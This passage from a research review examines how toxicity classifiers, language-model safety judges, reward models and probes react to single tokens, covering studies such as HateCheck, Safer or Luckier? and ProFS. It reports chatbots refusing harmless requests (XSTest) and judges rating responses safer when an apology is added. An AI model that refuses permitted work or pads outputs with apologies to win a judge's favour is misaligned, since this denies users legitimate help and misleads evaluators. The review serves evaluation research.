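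| Implicit insult to a group | hateful | 71 | 61 | 85 | 0 |

The classifiers almost never labelled harmless swearing as hateful. This is weak evidence against the idea that profane words decide labels, because these classifiers were meant to detect hate, not profanity. Swearing was also a poor clue to hate in the tweets used to train the two BERT models. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 70 per cent of the posts in one collection and 74 per cent in the other contain explicit language. Only about one post in twenty was hateful. Jin and colleagues' precedent is about whether a sentence is profane, and a judge of profanity would be right to flag someone who swears about forgotten keys.

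Slurs had a much stronger effect. All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. SiftNinja flagged 81 per cent of the reclaimed uses and 50 per cent of the hateful ones. The two tests probably don't contain the same mix of slurs, so the comparison is rough, but the classifiers clearly weren't separating friendly uses from hostile ones. In some dialects and communities these slurs are everyday words, so a filter like this would often silence members of the groups it should protect.

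Negation had too little effect on Perspective API, which labelled 96 per cent of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful, about the same rate as for openly hateful statements. The word "no" is critical because it reverses the message for a human reader, but the classifier's labels hardly depended on it. Automatic judges can therefore respond too little to critical tokens as well as too much to unimportant ones. A masking experiment with such a judge would wrongly suggest that "no" is unimportant.

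SiftNinja did well on sentences that negated or quoted hate, but only because it labelled almost everything harmless. It missed 91 per cent of the hateful sentences, including all of the implicit insults, such as the remark that a group belongs in a zoo.

Röttger and colleagues also compared sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets correctly classified 35 per cent of the sentences about women and about 70 per cent of those about each of the other six groups. Perspective API was correct about 80 per cent of the time for every group, so the differences between groups that Dixon and colleagues had found in 2017 no longer showed up in this test. But it still labelled 46 per cent of the sentences praising a group as hateful, so similar accuracy across groups doesn't rule out an effect from naming a group at all.

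These results describe tools from December 2020 and January 2021, so they are out of date as a guide to any current product. They still matter for interpreting the many studies from that period that used such tools as judges.

### Harm without an offensive word

Hartvigsen and colleagues built their dataset to test for the opposite error, in which harmful text passes because it contains no offensive word. They had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements, half toxic and half harmless, about 13 minority groups. Of these statements, 98.2 per cent contain no word from a list of swear words and slurs. One of the toxic statements is that the members of a group have been "bred to be good at sports and entertainment".

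They tested two classifiers, HateBERT and a version of the language model RoBERTa, that earlier researchers had trained to detect toxic text. They measured how often a classifier gave a random toxic statement a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Both classifiers scored 0.57. After further training on the new statements, their scores rose to 0.96 and 0.93. Such classifiers can evidently learn to recognise implicit toxicity if their training data contain enough examples of it.

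The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers generated some of the statements to fool HateBERT. The high scores also need some care, because the same model wrote the training and test statements. On three collections of hateful text that people had written or helped to write, HateBERT's scores rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71, and RoBERTa improved less. So in 2022 these classifiers still often missed hatred that didn't contain familiar words.

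People also found implicit toxicity harder to judge. Three annotators rated each of 792 statements for harm on a scale of 1 to 5, and Hartvigsen and colleagues sorted the ratings into toxic, ambiguous and non-toxic. All three agreed on 55 per cent of the statements. Their kappa was 0.46, about half that for HateCheck. So some of the classifiers' apparent errors are on statements that readers also disagree about.

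Implicitly toxic statements can still have critical tokens. On average, annotators gave a harm rating of at least 4 out of 5 to a statement that "we do not need to mention trans people" in an article about LGBTQ+ issues. Deleting "not" would turn it into a call to include them. The label depends on that one word, which would not be on a list of toxic words.

### Replies that depend on the prompt

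Sometimes a response is harmful only in light of what came before it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a chatbot answering "I think so" to the claim that black people are all violent. Their dataset, DiaSafety, has about 11,500 pairs of prompts and replies, and annotators had judged the replies safe on their own. Given only the replies, Perspective API had an F1 of 11.5 for finding unsafe ones, compared with 48.1 for random labels. A judge given only "I think so" ought to call it safe, so these misses aren't really mistakes.

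When the judge saw the prompt and the reply together, its F1 for unsafe replies rose to 57.7, but its F1 for safe replies fell from 70.2 to 58.8. Sun and colleagues think it was reacting to toxic words in some of the prompts. If so, it would also flag a reply that disagrees with a racist remark, and the higher F1 for unsafe replies doesn't mean it connected the reply to the prompt.

A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on this data did much better, with an F1 of 84.7 for unsafe replies. When it also had to name the kind of harm, it averaged 84.0 with the prompt and 70.6 without it. The score of 70.6 is surprisingly high for replies that are supposed to look harmless. Some replies contain words that reveal the kind of harm, especially those in which a chatbot gives unqualified medical advice, where the classifier's F1 was 90.9 even without the prompt. The researchers had used other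 classifiers to pick out medical advice and expressions of agreement when they labelled the data, which would make such words more reliable clues than they are in ordinary conversation.

The reply "I think so" also shows that counting critical tokens only in the response can miss words in the prompt that affect the verdict. Changing "so" to "not" makes the reply harmless, but so does changing "violent" to "welcome" in the prompt and keeping the reply the same. Similarly, in VitaminC, an edit to the evidence could change the verdict on an unchanged factual claim.

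### Language models as judges

Developers now often ask a language model to judge safety. The model can read the whole exchange and doesn't need to be trained on labelled posts, so it might depend less on individual words than a classifier trained on such posts.

*XSTest* (2023) gives some reason to suspect that wording can mislead automatic judges. Its prompts test whether chatbots refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time often did, which the paper attributes to "lexical overfitting", or too much sensitivity to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed questions about how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball as "not meaningful". But refusing a request is different from judging a finished text. A chatbot tuned to refuse when in doubt might still correctly label an explanation of how to inflate balloons as harmless.

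In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer, or whether both were equally safe. The responses came from a collection of 2,303 pairs, which various models wrote in answer to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm.

In one test, the researchers paired each response with a copy that had an apology added at the start. The copy was otherwise identical, including any harmful content, so they counted a tie as the right answer. They repeated the test with other changes in place of the apology: a closing offer of further help, a made-up source, and a longer paraphrase. In a more realistic test, they took responses from two models, added the apology to all of one model's responses, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table gives the results for six of the judges. In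 the paired-copy test, a score of 100 means the judge always chose the altered version, and −100 means it always chose the original. A positive figure in the last column means the judge favoured whichever response came first.

| Judge | Apology, copies | Closing offer, copies | Apology, win rate | Order, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −14 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 13 | −15 |
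| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −4 | −8 | 0 |

The apology matters less in practice than the 97 for GPT-4 Turbo suggests. When two responses are otherwise identical, a judge that gives the apology even a little weight will choose the same version every time. When the responses differed in other ways, the apology moved GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts by 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similarly safe models.

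The closing offer is a rough control because it also adds a sentence without changing the rest of the response. It had much less effect on most judges than the apology did, so adding text in general can't explain the apology's effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that models often apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so apologies and safe responses tend to occur together.

GPT-4 Turbo judged a response more favourably when it contained an apology, Command R judged the same response with the same apology less favourably, and Command R Plus almost ignored the apology. This disagreement is the strongest evidence that the apology's influence comes from the judge. If the apology changed how safe the response was, we would expect the judges to move in the same direction.

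Longer wording had little effect on the judges. When the researchers had a model rephrase responses at greater length without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. When comparing copies of the same response, several judges preferred the shorter version. Earlier studies had found that judges favour long answers, but the longer answers in those studies could also contain more information. Naming a made-up source usually counted against a response. The order of the two responses had a larger effect than any change of wording, up to 29 points.

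Judges that agreed more often with people weren't consistently less sensitive to such details. Their agreement with the majority of three human annotators ranged from 62 to 71 per cent. If most of the safe responses in a test include an apology, a judge can score well by treating an apology as a sign of safety. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts.

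These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their figures may not hold for current ones. The newer GPT-5.4 Pro's verdicts on factual accuracy hardly changed when Aarnes and Setty spelled out a number in words and changed nothing else. By contrast, the string-matching judge that Jin and colleagues used for some of their factual questions would reject "twelve" if the answer key had "12".

### Scoring every one-word answer

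A reward model is a judge that gives a response a score instead of a label. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, then use its scores to train a chatbot. If a reward model gives some words too much weight, the chatbot may learn to use or avoid them.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten openly available reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Because each answer was a single token, the experiment shows how these judges score a word on its own. It doesn't measure how much one word affects the score of a long answer.

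The highest scores mostly make sense. One small model from the developer Ray2333 gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and another from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom". The lowest scores are stranger. The first model gave very low scores to slurs and words for violence, but also to "blacks" and "pathologist". The second gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was second from the bottom. Irrelevance can't be the whole explanation, because code fragments are even less relevant to the question than "homosexuals", yet nearly all of them scored higher.

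Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minorities appear too often in the examples marked as bad, the same cause Dixon and colleagues had found in toxicity data. They couldn't confirm this, because developers of reward models document their training data poorly.

The reward models' rankings also differed from people's. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users compared about 7,500 things, people and ideas from Wikipedia in pairs, choosing which they ranked higher. "Black people" came about 200th in the users' ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models'. The users aren't a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question from the models, but these differences are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

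Common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones, which could be a problem because a word's frequency has no bearing on how good an answer it is. Some of the effect arises because positive words are more common in English. When the question asked for the "best" thing, frequency had a clear positive effect in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers adjusted for the words' emotional tone. When it asked for the "worst" thing, the effect remained clear in eight after that adjustment.

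The score also depended on the question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings scored higher than positive ones, so a reward model doesn't just add up a fixed value for each word. Different reward models also didn't agree closely. On the list from EloEverything, five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A token that strongly affects one reward model's score may therefore have little effect on another's.

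### Deleting the most common words

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) deleted some of the words in chatbot responses to find out which words affect a reward model's choice between full-length responses. The responses came in pairs from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, and people had chosen the better one in each pair. PairRM, a reward model from 2023, scored complete and shortened versions of both responses. The researchers counted how often PairRM gave the higher score to the response that people had chosen. Random guessing would match people's choices 50 per cent of the time.

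| What was left of the responses | Agreement with people | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Only the most frequent tokens | 51.7% | 0.09 |
| Everything except the most frequent tokens | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| Everything except as many randomly chosen tokens | 56.7% | 0.60 |

The frequent tokens are mostly punctuation, formatting marks and words such as "the" and "of". Given only these tokens, PairRM could barely predict which response people preferred, but deleting them still reduced agreement by 6.4 points. The last row is the reason not to conclude from this drop that the tokens carry a fair amount of information.

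Deleting many words makes a response shorter and less grammatical, which can change an automatic judge's verdict whichever words are missing. When the researchers deleted the same number of tokens at random, agreement fell by 11.1 points, more than it fell when they deleted the frequent tokens. The drop after deleting the frequent tokens therefore isn't evidence that those tokens matter. Zhang and colleagues' masking test on SAFECONV doesn't include a comparison with random deletion.

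Saini and colleagues' result supports the idea that some tokens influence a judge disproportionately, but gives less support to the idea that these tokens are few. In this dataset, 69 kinds of token make up 55 per cent of the text, as split by the tokenizer of the language model Qwen. If the deletion test removed a similar share, the influential tokens still made up nearly half of each response. Testing whether only a few tokens have this influence would require deleting a handful of the remaining words, chosen in advance, and comparing the effect with that of deleting a handful at random.

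PairRM is also a weak judge, since it agreed with people only about two-thirds of the time even on complete responses. No human raters chose between the shortened versions. People can often guess a missing "the" or "of", so the frequent tokens may affect their choices even less than PairRM's.

### Training without the common words

Saini and colleagues then tested whether a language model learns better when its training ignores the frequent tokens. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each token in a response, DPO calculates

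*a* = log(probability under the new model) − log(probability under the original model).

It adds up these values for the preferred response and for the rejected one, and training increases the difference:

margin = β × (sum of *a* over the preferred response − sum of *a* over the rejected response),

where β is a constant. Every token in both sums has the same weight. Saini and colleagues set the weight to zero for any kind of token that made up more than 0.2 per cent of the training responses, which came to about 50 kinds. The model still reads these tokens as context for the ones that follow, but they no longer count directly towards the margin.

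With this change, Llama 3 8B won 53.1 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares chatbot answers, up from 50.4 per cent with ordinary DPO. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 49.7 to 52.8 per cent. Both models also improved slightly on two other tests judged by OpenAI models.

The gains depend heavily on how many kinds of frequent token Saini and colleagues ignored. When they ignored only the 25 most frequent, Llama's win rate was 48.2 per cent, worse than with ordinary DPO. When they ignored 100, it fell to 42.7 per cent. If frequent tokens were simply noise, ignoring 25 of them should have helped a little. The researchers don't explain why it made the model worse, and a benefit that appears at only one of three settings could be partly luck.

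The training experiment also has a weaker control than the deletion test. For comparison, the researchers ignored 50 randomly chosen kinds of token, and the win rate hardly changed, at 50.2 per cent. But most kinds of token are rare, so 50 random kinds would usually make up almost none of the text, while the 50 frequent kinds made up 36 per cent of Llama's text in a separate count. In a count with Qwen's tokenizer, it took about 21,000 random kinds on average to cover as much text as the 52 most frequent. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that ignoring any third of the text would have had the same effect as ignoring the common words.

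Saini and colleagues also used an automatic judge, rather than people, to choose the preferences for this training. Each model wrote five answers to a prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. Other automatic judges marked the results of the training. ArmoRM is one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, and the one that ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach* above everything else.

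The ignored tokens are a poor match for Jin and colleagues' list. The frequent tokens that Saini and colleagues report include the digits 1 to 4 for Llama 3 and 0 to 5 for Qwen. Many of these digits probably number list items, but a training method that ignores them also ignores parts of the dates and numbers on Jin and colleagues' list. The tests compared the overall quality of answers and didn't check dates or quantities separately, so the method could have made the models less accurate about them without lowering their scores.

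## Where a model's internal states register toxicity and error

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and recalculates that vector at every layer. The vector has a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Some researchers have looked for a few directions that are associated with toxic language. Others have looked for the tokens whose vectors best indicate whether an answer is correct. Finding such directions or tokens doesn't show that a few tokens decide whether an output is judged toxic or incorrect.

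A direction may correspond to swear words without causing a model to write toxic text. A researcher who can detect a wrong answer from the vector at "Madrid" may also be able to detect it from the vector at the next comma. Showing that a token causes a label requires changing the token and checking whether the label changes, as Zhang and colleagues did when they hid the unsafe words in SAFECONV.

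### A toxic subspace from masked sentences

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language*, started from nearly the same assumption as Jin and colleagues, that a small subset of the tokens in a toxic sentence contributes disproportionately to its toxicity. They used BERT, which can turn a whole sentence into a single vector. They then looked for a toxic subspace, a small set of directions in which toxic sentences differ from the same sentences with the toxic words masked. Their method has five steps:

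1. Mask each token of a toxic sentence in turn, and keep the version that a classifier rates least likely to be toxic.
2. Mask further tokens in the same way, one at a time, until the classifier's toxicity probability falls below 0.25.
3. Subtract the masked sentence's vector from the original sentence's vector.
4. Find the main directions of these differences with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Keep seven of the top 32.
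5. Remove the seven directions from a sentence's vector by projection:

*ŵ* = *w* − [(*w* · *v*₁)*v*₁ + … + (*w* · *v*₇)*v*₇].

Here *w* is the sentence's vector, *v*₁ to *v*₇ are the seven directions (each of length 1), and *w* · *v*₁ measures how far *w* extends along *v*₁. The result, *ŵ*, has no component left in any of the seven directions.

The first two steps search for *S*, the smallest set of tokens that changes the label when masked, although masking the best token at each step may not find the smallest set. Wang and colleagues chose the tokens using the classifier that Dixon and colleagues had retrained to react less to words such as "gay". It usually picked plausible words, but in a comment that called someone's defence of Trump "simply pathetic really pathetic", it masked only the first "pathetic", and most readers would still find the rest rude. Wang and colleagues don't report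 how many tokens they had to mask on average, so the study assumes that toxicity is concentrated in a few words without measuring whether it is.

To test the subspace, they trained a simple classifier on BERT's sentence vectors and ran it on 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic sentences from each of three collections. Before the projection, it labelled between 834 and 890 of each thousand toxic sentences as toxic. Afterwards it labelled none from Civil Comments, 14 from Wikipedia discussions, and 98 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences scored by Perspective API. Directions from one collection also worked on another. The classifier flagged only one toxic Wikipedia comment after the seven Civil Comments directions were removed, but still flagged 170 after the RealToxicityPrompts directions were removed.

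These numbers don't prove that the toxicity has gone, even where they fall to zero. Projection removes whatever all the sentences have in common along a direction as well as what sets the toxic ones apart, and that can push every sentence to the same side of the classifier's boundary. This effect seems to appear in a test in which Wang and colleagues removed one direction at a time from the Wikipedia sentences. The classifier had originally labelled 1,001 of the 2,000 sentences toxic. After they removed only the fifth direction, it labelled 1,978 toxic, although the vectors had barely changed (their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.983, where 1 means the same direction). Removing that direction can't have turned nearly a thousand harmless comments into abuse. Training a new classifier on the altered vectors would have been a better test.

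Wang and colleagues also chose not to generate text from the altered vectors, because generation could itself have affected toxicity. Their study identifies directions that strongly affect one classifier, but it can't show whether removing them changes the text a model generates.

### Editing a model's weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) tested generated text in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, presented at ICLR 2025. Their method, ProFS, needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, the same kind of paired data that DPO uses. They took the non-toxic sentences from Wikipedia and used a language model's toxic versions of them.

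At each layer they put the vectors of the toxic sentences in a table *X*⁺, one row per sentence, and those of the non-toxic sentences in a table *X*⁻. They then calculated

*T* = (*X*⁺ − *X*⁻)(*I* − *P*_μ),

where *I* leaves a vector unchanged and *P*_μ keeps only its component along μ, the average non-toxic vector. Multiplying by *I* − *P*_μ therefore removes that component from the differences. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, gives the main directions *v*₁ to *v*ₖ of *T*. The last step removes these directions from the weights *W* of the layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately:

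*W*_edited = (*I* − *P*_toxic)*W*, where *P*_toxic = *v*₁*v*₁ᵀ + … + *v*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ.

After the edit, the feed-forward block's output has no component along those *k* directions. Uppaal and colleagues edited only the middle and later layers because editing the early ones harmed the model's fluency more.

To interpret a direction, the researchers compared it with the vector the model uses to predict each token in its vocabulary, and listed the closest tokens. The table shows their results for the fourteenth layer of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019.

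| Direction | Closest tokens |
|---|---|
| Average, μ | a comma, "and", "the" |
| First | swear words and sexual insults |
| Second | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" |
| Third | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" |
| Fourth | "nation", "globalization", "empire" |

The first direction is plainly about swearing. The second is less clear. "Really" and "kinda" are casual rather than toxic, and toxic sentences may differ from Wikipedia sentences in formality as well as rudeness. Uppaal and colleagues removed two directions from GPT-2 but ten from each of the larger models. If the larger models resemble GPT-2, several of those ten have little to do with swearing.

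The next table compares ProFS with DPO. Toxicity is the average score, out of 100, that the Detoxify classifier gave to the models' continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Capability is average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, which were not run on GPT-2.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Capability, original | Capability, DPO | Capability, ProFS |
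|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did in four of the five models, using 500 pairs of data against DPO's 2,000, and barely changed the models' capability. So a few directions influence how toxic a model's text is. But they don't account for most of the toxicity, because every edited model kept more than half of its original toxicity score, and OPT kept 94 per cent.

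A low toxicity score can also come from a model that has stopped writing coherently. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects the average vector, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9, but its output became nonsense. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9. With the step, it was 32.5.

ProFS still worked when the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs, which they present as robustness to bad data. It is robust to these swaps because reversing a difference vector changes its sign but not the line it lies on, so the decomposition finds the same directions either way. This also means that the method detects how the two sentences in a pair tend to differ, regardless of which one is toxic. Calling the result a toxic subspace therefore depends on having chosen pairs that differ mainly in toxicity.

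### Rebuilding what was removed

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, argue that the unit of removal matters. A feed-forward block produces its output by adding up stored vectors, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the token:

output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … .

Earlier researchers had looked for individual "toxic vectors" among the model's stored vectors. Duan and colleagues ranked them all by how closely they matched a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic comments, then switched off the top 500. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba.

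The researchers' explanation for the small drop in toxicity is that the remaining vectors can add up to the same toxic output, partly because the weights can be negative. One vector in Qwen3 has "adjacent" among its closest tokens, but it pushes the model towards swear words when its weight is negative. A list of the tokens closest to a vector therefore describes only what the vector does when its weight is positive. But the drop may be small simply because the researchers removed so few vectors. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 of them, so 500 is roughly half a per cent, and the rest of the toxicity may come from the others.

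They also found that the main direction of difference changes from layer to layer. In Qwen3's layers 21 and 22 it corresponds to swear words, but in layer 27 the closest tokens include "Conference" and "Broadcasting". They conclude that ProFS, which treats each layer separately, picks up noise in some layers, and they propose a single toxic subspace shared by all layers.

One of their arguments for a shared subspace is weak. They added 100 times a swearing direction from layer 20 to the average vector at layers 0 and 27, and the closest tokens became swear words. But finding the closest tokens involves only multiplication and addition, so adding a large enough multiple of a swearing direction to any vector will give swear words, even if the layers share nothing. The similarity between the directions found in some neighbouring layers, such as 20 and 21, is better evidence, although the directions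 in other layers differ.

GloSS, which Duan and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, collects candidate directions from every layer as ProFS does, then scores each by how many of its closest tokens appear on a list of bad words. It combines the highest-scoring directions into one subspace and removes that subspace from the feed-forward weights. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

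| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS | GloSS | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The last column is the most useful for the claim about concentration because it shows that removing the same number of random directions left toxicity almost unchanged. The effect of GloSS therefore doesn't come from damaging the model in general, which is good evidence that the chosen directions help to cause toxic output. GloSS's advantage over ProFS is small for two of the four models. Asking a model to check its own output, without any editing, did about as well as GloSS on Qwen3-8B and Llama.

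### Editing the wrong layers

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (2025), Das, Kumar and colleagues looked for where toxic completions originate in GPT2-XL before editing the model. They used 1,298 prompts that look fairly harmless but usually lead the model to write something toxic. In their method, causal tracing, the model first completes the prompt normally. The researchers then scramble the most toxic phrase in the prompt, which makes the toxic completion less likely. Finally, they restore the original internal values at one place at a time and measure how much of the toxic completion's probability comes back.

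Restoring the first six layers had the largest effect for most prompts. But editing the layers that tracing had picked reduced toxicity less than editing randomly chosen ones, the opposite of what we would expect if those layers held the cause. When the researchers trained several random layers to produce a stock refusal, the share of toxic completions fell from 62.9 to 28.6 per cent. Training the traced layers lowered it only to 53.4 per cent. When the training target was instead the first word of a harmless completion, the share was 45.8 per cent with random layers and 57.4 per cent with traced ones.

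Das and colleagues found that editing random layers damaged the text more than editing the traced ones, and they saw some of the output degenerate. Perplexity, which was 78 in the original model, showed this difference only in the harmless-word experiments, where it was 129 for random layers and 99 for the traced ones. It was about 106 in both stock-refusal experiments. Some of the apparent detoxification may therefore be a loss of coherence, as it was when Uppaal and colleagues left out their protective step.

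Tracing helped more when the researchers trained the model to avoid the toxic word without supplying a replacement. On 100 prompts, changing the traced layers left 22.3 per cent of completions toxic with a perplexity of 102, compared with 19.4 per cent and 126 for layers picked at random from the first 15. Tracing therefore helped limit the damage to the model, but it didn't find the most effective place to reduce toxicity. Restoring a layer's values shows that the layer can carry the toxic completion, but other layers may also be able to carry or block it. The study covers one old model, and the researchers didn't test the edits on other prompts.

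### Fewer swear words, or less abuse?

All these editing experiments rely on automatic toxicity scores, so a model that learns to swear less may score well while expressing the same hostility. Uppaal and colleagues report that both ProFS and DPO make swear words less probable and common tokens more probable. In their analysis of toxic vectors, Duan and colleagues scored only the first ten tokens of each continuation, and one obscenity can largely determine the score of such a short text.

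In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly object that toxic meaning often emerges only from a whole passage, and that directions found by comparing averages may predict toxicity without causing it. They instead start from toxic text that the model has written. They remove each token in turn and mark it as toxic if a classifier's toxicity score for the passage falls far enough. For each marked token, they calculate which change in the model's final vector would most increase that token's probability. They take the main directions of these changes as a subspace and remove part of it while the model writes.

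This method changes what the model writes more directly, but it still depends on single tokens. When a model's last step compares the final vector with each token's output vector, the change that most favours a word points towards that word's output vector and away from the average of the likely alternatives. The subspace therefore consists largely of directions towards particular offensive words, so removing it is almost guaranteed to make those words less likely. Toxicity fell from 50.4 to 31.4 per cent in Mistral 7B, but only from 54.3 to 53.9 per cent in GPT-2 Medium, where ProFS reduced it to 24.5 per cent.

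One of Singh and colleagues' examples shows the limit of this approach. Given a prompt that ends "I'm starting to think she's full", Mistral completed the phrase with an obscenity, and the classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.93. After the intervention, the model wrote "of it" and the score fell to 0.0006. The intervention succeeded in removing the profanity, but "full of it" makes the same accusation in milder words, so a reader judging whether the remark is insulting would have little reason to change the label.

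### Where correctness is readable

For factual answers, researchers usually look for informative token positions as well as directions. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector at one token and predicts whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on ten sets of questions and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared several positions, including the "exact answer tokens", such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

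Exact answer tokens are those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards. This definition is close to Jin and colleagues' idea of a critical token. The researchers found exact answer tokens by asking a language model to extract the answer from the response, rather than by modifying tokens.

The table shows results for two of the models on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and on mathematics problems. The scores are AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

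| Token that the probe reads | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The exact answer token gave the best result in every column, by a wide margin in mathematics but by only 0.02 for Llama 3 on trivia. Orgad and colleagues conclude that information about truthfulness is highly localized. This pattern matches the short answers discussed earlier, in which one word is critical to answering the question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a 2026 follow-up, also marks the important words in the question. In its example, a question about the capital of South Carolina, "South Carolina" and "capital" are exact question tokens and "Columbia" is the exact answer token.

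But the token where a probe can detect correctness isn't necessarily the one that makes the answer correct. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, scored between 0.72 and 0.77 in the table, so it can't be detecting a false name. Orgad and colleagues think it reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, which would make it more like a measure of difficulty. Probing the token just after the answer also worked about as well as probing the last answer token. In the sentence about Hartford, the token after the answer is a comma, which doesn't make the sentence true.

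The signal doesn't control what the model writes either. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a model repeatedly gave a wrong answer even though its internal vectors could be used to pick out the right one. None of these probing experiments replaced an answer token to see how a judge's label changed, so they don't directly measure a token's influence on the label.

### Flagging invented names

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes that score every token of a long response as the model writes it. The paper focuses on entities such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations, a list similar to Jin and colleagues'.

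To produce the training data, models answered thousands of questions on subjects including biology, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The last two labels were both counted as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person could be put in the same class as an invented one. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

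The simplest version of the probe calculates

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*),

where *h*ᵢ is the vector at token *i*, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest *p*ᵢ among its tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe reached an AUC of 0.87 in telling supported entities from hallucinated ones, and 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model's layers. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71 and took much more computation.

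The probes focus sharply on single tokens partly because of how they were trained. In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so Obeso and colleagues gradually changed the training objective until the probe needed just one high score anywhere in a hallucinated span. Because this objective favors concentrating on one token, the resulting pattern isn't independent evidence that errors are concentrated.

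The evaluation also compares entities only with other entities, so it doesn't measure what share of false statements contain an invented entity. A false reason built from correct names, as in the sentence about why Marie Curie moved to Paris, would count as an error only if the annotation happened to include it. The annotation did sometimes include longer phrases. In a legal answer, both the annotation and the probe flagged the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego", where the error isn't in the city's name.

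### How far the signals carry

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Their probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as different tests of factual recall. When applied to tasks that need different skills, the probes did no better than simple measures based on the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. If the model had one general direction for truth, a probe trained on one kind of question should have worked on others.

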